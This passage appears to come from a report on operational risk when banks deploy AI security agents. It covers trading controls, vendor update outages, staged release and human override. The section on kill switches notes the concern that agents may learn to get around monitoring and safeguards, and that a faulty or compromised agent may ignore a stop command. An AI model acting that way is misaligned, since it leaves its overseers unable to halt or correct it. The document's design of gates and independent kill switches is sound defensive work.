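Other researchers emphasize the state of the market before the crash. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs that firms offering to buy and sell had increasingly been dealing with better-informed traders. That would have given those firms a reason to withdraw whether or not anyone placed a large order. A study cited in *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) estimated that, at the peak, 95% of trading was a reaction to other trading. In simulations, the price fell much less when researchers reduced either the size of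 the large sale or the number of high-frequency traders.

In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that the Flash Crash had "no one culprit". The official report had ruled out manipulation, but in 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based near London, with placing deceptive orders that they said had contributed to the crash. Slides for *The Flash Crash*, a study of trading records from that day, cite a survey taken a month later in which more than 80% of US retail financial advisers blamed "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading". The survey measured advisers' opinions and does not establish what caused the crash.

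The evidence that the pause helped is also limited. SEC (2010) slides show the rebound starting at the pause, but nobody can know whether prices would have recovered without it.

### What trading rules require

In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers with direct access to US markets. They must have controls reasonably designed to block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or appears to be a mistake or a duplicate. They must also review these controls at least once a year. The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year when its software failed. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, and the SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

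Since 2018, an EU regulation called RTS 6 has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their orders that have not yet led to trades. More generally, a control that stops an automated system at once is called a kill switch. RTS 6 also requires firms to limit how many times a strategy can repeat. Once it reaches the limit, the system must switch itself off until an authorised employee restarts it. Such a limit could have stopped Power Peg within seconds.

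A kill function doesn't undo completed trades. If Knight had stopped its program after ten minutes, it would still have held about $1.5 billion of unwanted positions, assuming they built up at the average pace.

Exchanges use circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt activity when it crosses a set limit. The five-second pause in the E-Mini is one example. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes another, which US exchanges introduced as a trial after the Flash Crash. If the price of an S&P 500 stock moved 10% or more within five minutes, trading in that stock stopped for the next five minutes. The SEC had said such a pause would give buyers and sellers time to return and agree on a reasonable price.

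US markets already had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but they did not trip because the Dow Jones share index fell about 9% and the lowest threshold was 10%. In 2013 the exchanges lowered the first threshold to a 7% fall in the S&P 500. A broad limit can miss severe damage in one place, so a bank needs narrow limits too. At a bank with 10 million customers, 3,000 frozen accounts might look unremarkable, but the harm would be serious if they all belonged to one employer's staff on payday. Regulators and exchanges revise their thresholds, so a bank that borrows a figure from these rules should check that it is current.

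### Five controls for security agents

A trading limit works because it sits between the trading program and the market. Engineers can put a similar gate between a security agent and the tools that freeze accounts or isolate computers. The gate is a small, separate program that checks each request against fixed rules and refuses any that break them. It doesn't need to judge whether the agent is right about an attack.

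One rule would cap the number of accounts that the agent can freeze in a minute. The gate should count requests rather than completed freezes. If it counts only completed freezes and each takes 30 seconds, an agent that requests 2,000 a minute will have sent 1,000 requests before the first one counts. Some of Knight's position limits had a similar flaw because they ignored orders that the firm had sent but that had not yet led to trades. The cap should also cover all the bank's agents together, or ten agents could each freeze the maximum.

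Another rule would list systems that the agent may never isolate, such as the servers that send payments, the staff login service and the gate itself. Reed and colleagues argue that organisations must use technical means to restrict what an agent can do, because policies for reviewing its decisions are not enough. Writing "never isolate the payments server" in the agent's instructions would be a weak control, since the agent might misread or ignore them. The list also prevents automatic isolation of a protected server that an attacker has reached, so staff must still be able to isolate it themselves, and it needs closer monitoring than other machines.

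Narrow permissions reduce the harm the agent can do if the gate fails. An agent that protects branch laptops could have a login that works only on those laptops and expires after an hour. Agents can recruit other agents, as Reed and colleagues note, so any helper should receive no more access than the agent that called it.

Automatic reversal ends an action unless someone confirms it. The bank could, for instance, lift a freeze after 30 minutes if no analyst has renewed it. Exchanges reversed some of the damage from the Flash Crash by cancelling nearly 21,000 trades, but this took weeks, and a customer with a frozen account can't wait that long. Reversal can also make a problem worse, as it did when Knight removed its new code. The bank should record the state of each system before the agent changes it, and test that it can restore that state. It should also limit automatic reversal to cases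 where a short gap in protection is tolerable, since an attacker could wait for an isolation to expire.

Finally, the bank needs a kill switch that does not depend on the system it stops. The switch should cancel the agent's logins and close its connection to the gate. It should also delete any requests still waiting there, as a trading firm's kill function cancels unfilled orders. Telling the agent to stop is not enough, because a faulty or compromised agent may not obey. Reed and colleagues cite the concern that training may lead agents to find ways around monitoring and other safeguards.

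The switch must also work without the services that the agent can disable. If an agent wrongly suspends every administrator's account, and the kill switch requires an administrator to log in, the bank can't stop the agent until someone restores an account, which the agent may suspend again. A login kept outside the main identity service and beyond the agent's permissions avoids this problem.

### Working out a cap

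Suppose a bank's AI freezes accounts that thieves appear to have taken over. It averages six freezes a minute on an ordinary day, and the bank caps freezes at 20 a minute. If freezes were independent of each other, their number would follow a Poisson distribution, and the chance of needing more than 20 in any minute would be about 1.5 in a million. The cap would interfere with ordinary work less than once a year. Real fraud comes in bursts, so the bank should check the cap against its own records.

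The next example compares two emergencies, again with invented figures. In the first, a faulty update makes the AI try to freeze 2,000 genuine accounts a minute, at a cost of £40 each. In the second, thieves with stolen passwords enter 200 accounts a minute and take £500 from each one that the AI doesn't freeze. For simplicity, the example leaves out ordinary freezes and assumes that the AI recognises every theft.

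The bank also has to decide how to handle requests above the cap. It could refuse them or take a milder action, such as delaying payments out of those accounts for an hour. Suppose a delay costs £4 for each genuine customer and prevents 90% of the theft.

| Rule | Loss per minute from the faulty update | Loss per minute from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | £80,000 | Almost nothing |
| Refuse freezes above 20 a minute | £800 | £90,000 |
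| Delay payments above 20 a minute | £8,720 | £9,000 |

If the bank refused requests above the cap, one fault and one attack of 15 minutes each would cost it £1.36 million, compared with £1.2 million without a cap. This cap is worth having only if such faults are at least 14% more common than such attacks. Faster action by staff would reduce both losses but would not change the 14% threshold, because both grow at a steady rate until someone intervenes. Delaying payments above the cap instead of refusing them would reduce the total to about £270,000, so how the bank handles those payments matters more than whether it has a cap.

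A per-minute cap doesn't stop a slower fault. An AI that wrongly froze 20 accounts a minute would stay within the cap and freeze 28,800 in a day. A second cap of 500 freezes an hour, well above the usual 360, would stop it after 25 minutes.

Attackers can also exploit a cap. They could set off alarms on 20 low-value accounts every minute to use up the permitted freezes, then rob other accounts while the AI can't freeze them. The bank can reduce this risk by freezing the accounts with the most money at stake first and by keeping the size of the cap secret. The payment delay helps too, because it still protects accounts that the AI can't freeze.

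### Where the comparison with trading fails

When an exchange pauses trading, firms can wait without rivals taking advantage, but an attacker can carry on while a bank's defence is paused. A bank should therefore be able to stop the AI from acting while leaving its detection running. The AI could keep raising alarms while its actions waited for approval, and simple rules could take over the most urgent decisions.

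The better this fallback is, the more readily staff should use the kill switch. Suppose the AI starts freezing accounts far faster than usual, and staff can't tell whether it is faulty or responding to a real attack. Let q be the probability that it is faulty, H the harm per minute if it is faulty and keeps running, and D the loss per minute if the attack is real and staff stop the AI. They should stop it when q is greater than D / (D + H). In the example with no cap, H is £80,000 and D is £100,000, so the threshold is about 56%. If simple rules could prevent 80% of the theft, D would fall to £20,000 and the threshold to 20%.

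A trading program is also easier to limit because nearly everything it does is an order with a price and a size. A security agent has many tools, and some have similar effects. If the gate blocks the agent from isolating the payments server, the agent might still stop payments by suspending the account that the payment software runs under. Capping the number of actions has a weakness too, since isolating one important server can do more harm than isolating 1,000 laptops. A bank can supplement its caps with a circuit breaker that measures the service itself. If the number of completed payments halved within a minute of an agent's action, for instance, the breaker could suspend the agent's permissions and alert staff.

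In April 2025 the Bank of England reported that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be in widespread use. Firms that traded with neural networks mostly ran them within fixed rules and kept a person involved, partly because these models can behave unexpectedly in market conditions unlike those in their training data. Security agents have the same problem when attackers invent new methods, so limits may contain them less well than decades of experience with simpler trading programs would suggest.

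The length of a useful pause also differs between trading and bank security. Five seconds was enough for trading programs to return to the E-Mini market, but a security analyst would barely have opened the alert in that time. A pause long enough for a person to investigate may give an intruder several more minutes inside the bank's systems.

The Flash Crash also shows that a stop's effect depends on who applies it. The exchange's pause covered everyone trading the E-Mini, whereas the firms' separate limits took buyers out of the market. Banks could cause a similar problem if their separate circuit breakers all disconnected them from the same payment partner on the same morning. A security vendor could act more like the exchange by requiring approval before isolation at all its clients when alarms surge. But if the alarms were real, this would slow every client's defences at once, and an attacker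 might set off false alarms to cause that delay. The vendor should therefore let any bank with independent evidence of an attack turn automatic isolation back on.

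## Releasing updates without causing failure everywhere at once

One faulty update from a security vendor can crash computers at all its clients on the same morning. Vendors send updates often because attackers keep changing their methods. On Windows, security products commonly run partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where they can watch every program and stop malicious ones. If an ordinary program fails, Windows usually closes it and keeps running, but a serious error in the kernel crashes the whole computer.

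### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how such an error reached millions of computers. The US company sells a monitoring program called a sensor. It releases new versions of the sensor's code and AI models in stages, and customers can stay one or two versions behind, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out files of rules that tell the sensor which behaviour to look for. In July 2024 it did not release these files in stages, so a bank that stayed two versions behind as a precaution could still receive a new rule file at the same time as everyone else.

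In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. The definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This made no difference at first because every rule accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read a 21st value. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a particular value in that field. The sensor tried to read past the end of its list of 20, and Windows crashed.

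Several checks did not detect the mismatch. All 12 automated test cases used the wildcard, and the program that validated new rules was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. Four earlier rule files had worked on customers' computers, but none tested the 21st field, so their success did not show that the field worked.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the world's total, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but staff at first had to repair the others by hand. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online by 29 July. If the company had sent the file to 1% of those devices first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed. CrowdStrike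 has since introduced staged release for rule files and lets customers choose where and when to install them.

The effects on banks varied. At JPMorgan Chase, a couple of thousand of about 16,000 cash machines stopped working, but online and mobile banking continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Thousands of JPMorgan Chase ATMs Down in Global IT Outage* (2024). Advisor Perspectives' *Trading Desks Disrupted, Bankers Go Home as Outages Sweep Globe* (2024) reported that some of the bank's staff couldn't log in and that it told some clients it couldn't process certain trades. XM's *What disruptions have been reported after the global tech outage?* listed problems with instant transfers at Australia's Commonwealth Bank and disruption at Capitec and Absa in South Africa. Britain's regulator, the FCA, saw minimal harm to consumers, according to its *CrowdStrike outage*. But some of the affected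 firms also supplied services to other financial firms, which increased the disruption.

No AI misjudged a threat in this outage, and CrowdStrike describes the rule files as separate from its AI detection. But the AI ran inside the sensor that crashed the computer, so its accuracy did not protect customers. A bank that had tested only how well the product recognised malware would have missed the fault.

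### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its products uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot (an automated program). The model needs a file listing its features, the traits of a request it considers. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bot.

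On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers were gradually changing access permissions in a database (Cloudflare, 2025). The change caused a query to return duplicate entries, which went into the feature file that the query builds. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software that read it could accept at most 200. The duplicates pushed the file over this limit. The software could not reject the file and keep the previous one, so it crashed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages.

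Cloudflare had rolled out the database change in stages, but not the file that the database produced. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had generated it, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, went down by coincidence. Errors began at about 11:20 UTC, and most traffic recovered by 14:30, after engineers installed an earlier file. For much of that time, most customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel. A bank that planned to switch off the bot filter there couldn't have done so unless someone was already logged in.

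The fault lay in the file and in the software that read it, so this failure wasn't an AI misjudgement either. But customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software did get wrong scores. For them, the same file caused no error pages and gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites with rules to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. A fault in the data supply can therefore make an AI security product give wrong answers, even if nobody has changed the model.

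### More patches, more chances of a fault

The number of updates has risen sharply since these two outages. The Bank of England's examples from early 2026 include the discoveries by Anthropic and Mozilla, and Palo Alto Networks, which itself sells security products. Palo Alto Networks' May update covered 26 publicly recorded flaws, compared with fewer than five in a usual month, and frontier AI models had found most of them.

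The number of flaws Microsoft fixes each month grew most after the Bank published its report. Microsoft fixed 206 in June, 622 in July, 1,411 in October and 1,235 in November, up from 63 the previous November, according to IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%* (2026). Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives 1,093 for November, and the difference equals the 142 flaws in Microsoft's Edge browser. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find so many.

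The Bank of England expects faster patching to cause more errors and disruption in all three of its scenarios, and advises firms to plan for it as a lasting condition. If one fix in 10,000 caused an outage, a bank applying 100 fixes a month would expect an outage about every eight years. At 1,400 a month, it would expect one about every seven months. Rushing could also make each fix less safe, because security teams often have to check that an update doesn't break other software, as Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) points out.

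There is suggestive but weak evidence that an update has already caused this kind of failure at a bank. On 16 November 2026 a fault at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments for hours, which the bank blamed on a software bug. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* relays a Fox Business report in which an FBI official traced the fault to a software release the bank had rolled out that morning. Neither account identifies the release as a security patch. IBTimes UK's *Chase Bank Outage* notes that the bank hasn't disclosed which hardware systems failed. It also corrects viral claims that four banks had crashed, as customers elsewhere saw delays on payments to or from Chase.

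Three days later, Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) linked the rush to patch software with recent disruptions, including some affecting bank accounts. One of the experts, Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells security testing, said that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without full testing, according to Head Topics' *Bank Regulators Probe JPMorgan Chase Outage as AI-Driven Patching Strains Systems* (2026). A person at one major bank described rushing to deal with recent patches. But the head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises large US banks, called the JPMorgan outage isolated, and his agency planned a closer investigation. A rushed patch remains a plausible cause, but nobody has publicly confirmed it.

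Few flaws need patching that urgently. Between January and early November 2026, about 95,000 new flaws entered the public catalogue, while the US government added only 217 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The security company VulnCheck counted 1,363 exploited flaws out of about 100,000, or 1.4%. Both counts leave out attacks that nobody has noticed, and a flaw can move onto the list at any time, because attackers can study a published patch to learn what it fixes. Even so, a bank can reserve its fastest process for a small number of patches and test the rest properly.

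### A staged release over 10,000 machines

Staged release means sending a change to a few systems first, and to the rest only if those keep working. Suppose a bank needs to patch 10,000 computers. It patches 100 first, then brings the total to 1,000, and then patches the rest. If the patch crashes every computer that installs it, and the bank notices during the first stage, 100 computers crash instead of 10,000.

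When a bank releases an update in stages, some machines get it later. An attacker may need only one unpatched machine to get in, so the bank should treat itself as exposed until it has patched them all.

This example uses invented figures. A hurried patch has a 1% chance of being faulty, and each crashed computer costs £500. A break-in through the flaw costs £20 million. The chance of a break-in in any hour is one in a million if nobody is exploiting the flaw yet, and one in a thousand if attackers already are. The table shows the average loss from a faulty patch plus the average loss from the extra exposure.

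| Release plan | Machines lost if the patch is faulty | Hours of exposure added | Average cost, flaw not yet exploited | Average cost, attackers exploiting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 10,000 | 0 | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| 15 minutes at 1%, 45 minutes at 10% | 100 | 1 | £520 | £20,500 |
| 2 hours at 1%, 4 hours at 10% | 100 | 6 | £620 | £120,500 |

If nobody is exploiting the flaw, the bank should clearly stage the release, and staging it over six hours costs only £100 more than staging it over one. The bank could reasonably take days, to give slower faults time to appear. If attackers are exploiting the flaw, a six-hour staged release is worse than updating every system at once, but a one-hour staged release is better than either. This is compatible with the NCSC's call to address flaws in connected systems within hours.

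The one-hour plan costs £20,000 in extra exposure and, if the patch is faulty, saves 9,900 machines, worth £4.95 million, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above about 0.4%. A patch that the bank trusts more, with a 0.1% chance of being faulty, should go to every machine at once, unless the bank can make waiting safer, for example by disconnecting the vulnerable service from the internet until it is patched.

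These figures assume that the first 100 machines reveal the fault. They probably would have with CrowdStrike's file, which crashed computers soon after they received it. But a patch might crash only one machine in 200, because it conflicts with an unusual program. The chance that 100 random machines include none of these is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. For 1,000 machines it is only 0.7%, which is why the 10% stage is worth having.

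The first group should also include every important type of machine, because testing an update on 100 branch laptops wouldn't reveal whether it works on a payments server. The bank should never update a server and its standby in the same stage. It also has to check that the last stage reached every machine, since Knight Capital's losses began with the one server its technicians had missed.

The bank or vendor also has to send out the same file it tested, not a new one from the same process. In Cloudflare's failure, the software generated a new file every five minutes, so a test group could have received a good file before a bad one went to everybody.

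### Undoing a bad update

Rollback means returning to the last version that worked. Cloudflare restored most of its traffic within minutes of testing an older file, because its machines could still receive files. CrowdStrike also withdrew its file quickly, but a computer that crashes while starting up may not stay on long enough to download the correction. A safer design keeps the previous file on each machine and returns to it automatically after, say, two failed starts.

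Rolling back a security patch reopens the flaw it fixed, so a bank should decide beforehand which services it would rather run unpatched for a day and which it would rather keep offline. Rolling back a file of detection rules is easier to accept because the bank loses only the newest rules.

### When a supplier changes its model

A bank may have no update to install if its language model runs on the supplier's computers. When the supplier replaces the model, the bank's next malware alert goes to the new one. Unless the supplier gives notice, the bank can learn of the change only by noticing that the answers are different.

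The bank can reduce this risk by using a fixed version. AI suppliers often let customers stay on a named version, which should not change, or always use the newest one. A named version lets the bank decide when to switch, but other parts of the system that affect the answers may change under the same name. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July 2026, a new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests even though the model had kept its name. Anthropic announced that change, but a supplier could adjust a classifier without telling anyone. Suppliers also retire old versions, so the contract should set a notice period and an overlap when both the old and new versions are available.

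To test the effects of changes, the bank can keep a set of past payments and alerts whose correct answers it knows. It should run them before each planned change, and every day to detect unannounced ones. The set has to be large. Suppose a change doubles the share of genuine payments that a model wrongly flags, from 0.5% to 1%. In a test of 1,000 genuine payments, the expected number of false positives rises from 5 to 10. If the bank investigates whenever it sees 10 or more, it will detect the change only about 54% of the time, and about 3% of tests will raise a false alarm when nothing has changed. With 10,000 payments and a threshold of 70, it would detect the change more than 99% of the time, with false alarms in fewer than 1% of tests.

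A large set of test cases can still have the same gap as CrowdStrike's 12 if every case leaves the same thing untested. The bank should add rare but legitimate events, such as an emergency move to a standby data centre at night. It should also check the format of the answers, because software built to read a number may fail if the new model returns a sentence. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so staff should run each case several times and compare the results with the old version's usual range of answers.

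The bank can then release the new model in stages, increasing the share of decisions it makes at each stage. In the earlier example of a bank with 10 million payments a day, a faulty update raised the share of genuine payments that the model flagged from 0.1% to 2%. If the new version had scored only 1% of payments, it would have refused about 2,000 genuine payments in a day instead of 200,000. Staff could have spotted the fault within an hour, because wrongful refusals in that 1% would have risen from about 4 an hour to about 83. A rise in missed fraud would take much longer to appear, so the bank has to rely mainly on its test cases to catch it.

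A bank can roll back an update only while the supplier still offers the old version. The bank should save that version's name with the thresholds and instructions that staff wrote for it, because the old model may block the wrong payments if it runs with the new model's thresholds. If the supplier has retired the old version, or a government has ordered its withdrawal, the bank will have to use its fallback.

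## Making human override work

A bank's policy may state that an employee can overrule any decision its AI makes. That statement is of little use at 3 am if an agent has isolated the payments server and the engineer on call doesn't know it. Human override is a person's power, in law and in practice, to prevent, stop or reverse an automated decision. A policy can grant the legal power, but using it takes notice, time, information, skill, authority and a working control. A bank can lack any of these while its policy stays the same, as in these invented examples:

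| What the engineer needs | How it can be missing |
|---|---|
| Notice | The agent records the isolation in a log that nobody reads at night |
| Time | The engineer has five minutes to object, but logging in from home takes ten |
| Information | The alert shows a risk score of 0.93 but not the evidence behind it |
| Skill | The engineer has never reconnected the server by hand |
| Authority | Only a director may approve reconnection, and the director is asleep |
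| A working control | The "reconnect" command travels through the server that the agent has isolated |

If each of the six conditions held on 95% of nights, independently of the others, the engineer could override the agent on only about 74% of nights. The FSB adds that people also need an incentive to intervene. An analyst will soon learn to approve the system's decisions if a manager questions every reversal but never an approval.

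### The hardest cases and the least practice

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, gives the classic explanation of why people struggle to take over from automatic systems. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, she argued, and leave operators with the rest, which tend to be hard and unusual. Automation also removes the everyday work through which operators learned how the plant behaves.

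Skills fade without practice because people recall most easily what they use often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, since operators learn mainly by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience.

Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant, whereas someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information. Constant monitoring doesn't solve this, because even highly motivated people can't watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. They also can't check each decision of a computer that works faster and considers more factors than they do,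 so they can only judge whether its results look acceptable.

Suppose ten analysts handle 200 malware alerts a day, or 20 each. The bank then introduces an agent that handles 99% of them. The analysts now share two alerts a day, so each gets about one a week, probably one the agent found difficult. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators get so little practice.

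Her paper offers an argument rather than measurements, but a recent medical study supports her point about fading skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared different patients in two periods, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall.

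### Experiments on automation bias

People can also fail to override a computer because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's advice instead of checking it. This bias leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem the computer has not flagged, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had participants monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer that told them when something needed attention. The computer was highly reliable but not perfect. When it failed to report an event, its users noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those working without it. When it recommended a wrong action, its users followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted it.

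Wrong automated advice also misleads experts, though less often than it misleads people with less experience. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

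Training people about AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output. All received a language model's advice on six written cases, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three. Those doctors averaged 73% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the others.

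There is less research on security analysts. In *LLMs in the SOC* (2025), Singh and colleagues examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts in a security operations centre asked a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly asked it to explain technical records or improve their writing, and kept the important decisions for themselves. This is encouraging, but the study did not measure how often they caught the model's mistakes.

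None of these experiments gives an error rate for a bank. A fraud analyst can phone the customer, which a radiologist reading a scan can't do. But Qazi and colleagues put errors into half of the cases that one group saw, while a bank's reviewer might see one error in a hundred and be less alert to it.

### Warnings dismissed in bulk: Citigroup, 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created orders worth $444 billion. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the units field instead of the value field. No AI was involved, but Citigroup relied on the trader to review warnings and decide whether to proceed, as a bank might rely on an analyst to review an agent's proposals.

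The trader did check the size of the order. One field on the screen multiplied the number of units by the price of the share index, but the outside data feed for that price was unavailable. The software used −1 as the price, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields showed the true total, but the trader didn't look at them.

The software then displayed 711 warnings in a single box, with only the first 18 visible. Reading them all at five seconds each would have taken almost an hour. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), only 65 were hard blocks, which a trader couldn't override. The trader could cancel everything or override all the others with one click, without scrolling. The warning about the order's total value should have been the most useful, but it showed only that the total was unavailable because market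 data was missing.

The trader clicked to override. Hard blocks removed $248 billion of the orders, and the trader then clicked "OK" in a final box to confirm the remaining $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

Other staff had a chance to intervene. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk. That desk did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. When share prices fell, it telephoned colleagues and searched the news for the cause. A separate monitoring team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders.

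Automatic controls blocked or suspended all but about $25 billion of the orders, while the trader's two confirmations did not stop any of them. But it was the trader who ended the incident, by cancelling the order after noticing an unexpected position in a different system. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The error cost it $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

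The FCA found that a hard limit on the total value would have prevented the incident, and Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. A bank's approval screen for security actions needs a similar limit. If an agent proposes to isolate 700 computers, the analyst should see the total and the most important machines first, and shouldn't be able to approve all the isolations with one click. The screen should also block approval when it can't calculate the total.

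### One faulty sensor: the Boeing 737 MAX

In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the pilots had to respond to MCAS, an automatic system that most pilots did not know existed. In each crash, a single sensor wrongly triggered MCAS, which then repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down (Fortune, 2020).

The first crash, of a Lion Air flight on 29 October 2018, killed all 189 people on board about 13 minutes after take-off, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019.

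US guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to this kind of fault within four seconds. An inquiry by the House Transportation Committee (2020) found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing did not share this result with the regulator, airlines or pilots.

The crews also had to deal with more than one clear fault. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, the US National Transportation Safety Board was concerned that the pilots' responses didn't match what the design had assumed. The board noted that official guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions without clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts would affect a crew.

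The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had a similar malfunction but landed safely. According to The Independent, a third pilot travelling as a passenger on the flight deck helped the crew solve the problem. One flight can't prove that an extra person makes the difference, but this pilot did not have to fly the aircraft while working out what was wrong. The official Indonesian report, quoted by the newspaper, found that the lack of information about MCAS in manuals and training had made diagnosis difficult.

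A bank can make the same mistake about response times. It might assume that an engineer will correctly judge an alarm on the payments server within 15 minutes, because engineers did so in a drill they were expecting. If the real time is two and a half times as long, as the test pilot's was, the engineer will need about 38 minutes. An attacker who does £2 million of damage every 15 minutes would do £5 million in that time. If a false alarm also costs £5 million, the agent should isolate the server without approval once the probability of a real attack reaches 50%, rather than the 71% calculated from the drill time. Underestimating how long engineers take would therefore lead the bank to automate too little.

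Requiring a second source before an agent isolates an important server protects the bank against faulty data feeds and faked traffic. The agent should also announce what it has done, so that the engineer doesn't mistake its action for a hardware failure or an attack. If the engineer reconnects the server, the agent shouldn't isolate it again on the same evidence.

### Alarms that failed silently: the 2003 blackout

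On 14 August 2003, a blackout in North America left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. One cause was that operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, did not know their alarms had stopped working. The official account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*.

The alarm software stalled shortly after 2:14 pm, and FirstEnergy had no alarm for this kind of failure. At 2:41 the main server running the software failed. The backup server took over the program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. Both server failures triggered automatic messages to the computer staff, who began repairs but didn't tell the control room. The staff restarted the main server at 3:08, and its checks showed every program running. The alarms were still frozen, but the staff didn't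 ask the operators whether the alarms were working.

FirstEnergy's restarted server was only partly working, which Shelby calls "grey failure" and compares with the silent degradation of AI models. A fraud system would be in the same condition if it still produced scores but no longer sent alerts to the analysts' queue.

Between 3:05 and 3:42, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines failed after touching overgrown trees. The operators saw no alarms and assumed that all was well. A neighbouring company had called at 2:32 about a brief failure on a shared line, but the operator dismissed the report because FirstEnergy's own system showed nothing. The control room told the computer staff about the missing alarms only at 3:42, about an hour and a half after the last valid alarm.

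If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have checked the lines by hand, though slowly, because the rest of the system was still collecting accurate data. By the time they discovered the problem, they judged the grid too unstable to risk the full restart that might have restored the alarms.

A bank can guard against this kind of failure by sending a harmless test alert through the whole system every few minutes, from the monitored computer to the analyst's screen, and raising a separate alarm if it doesn't arrive. It can also treat a long gap between alerts as a warning. If alerts arrive independently at an average of 12 an hour, the chance of half an hour without one is about 0.25%. When a customer or another bank reports a problem that the bank's own screens don't show, staff should check that the screens are working before they dismiss the report.

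### How many reviewers a bank would need

In the earlier example of a large bank, a model blocks about 11,800 payments a day, of which about 10,000 are genuine. A reviewer might be able to glance at each payment in three minutes, but to have a real chance of disagreeing with the model, they also have to read the customer's history and perhaps make a call, which might take six minutes. Reviewing every block would take 1,180 hours a day, or about 148 eight-hour shifts without breaks. If each employee works 220 days a year, the bank would need about 245 reviewers.

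Now suppose the bank pays for only 20 shifts a day but still requires a person to review every block. Reviewers then have 49 seconds for each payment. If a faulty update raises the number of blocks to about 200,000, they have less than three seconds. Every record would still carry a reviewer's name, so an auditor who checked only whether reviews took place would find nothing wrong.

The same reviewers could do more good by examining fewer payments more carefully. With 20 shifts spread over the day, they could review a random sample of 100 blocked payments in about an hour and a half. On a normal day, about 15 of the 100 would be fraudulent. After the faulty update, the average would be less than one. If the bank investigated whenever reviewers found fewer than five, it would detect the fault more than 99% of the time, and a healthy model would trigger an investigation less than once in 2,000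 samples. This assumes that the reviewers can tell which payments are fraudulent.

Reviewing a sample of blocked payments protects the service but does little for a customer whose payment isn't in the sample. That customer needs a fast way to challenge the block, such as confirming the payment in the bank's app. The FSB counts these appeals as a form of human oversight.

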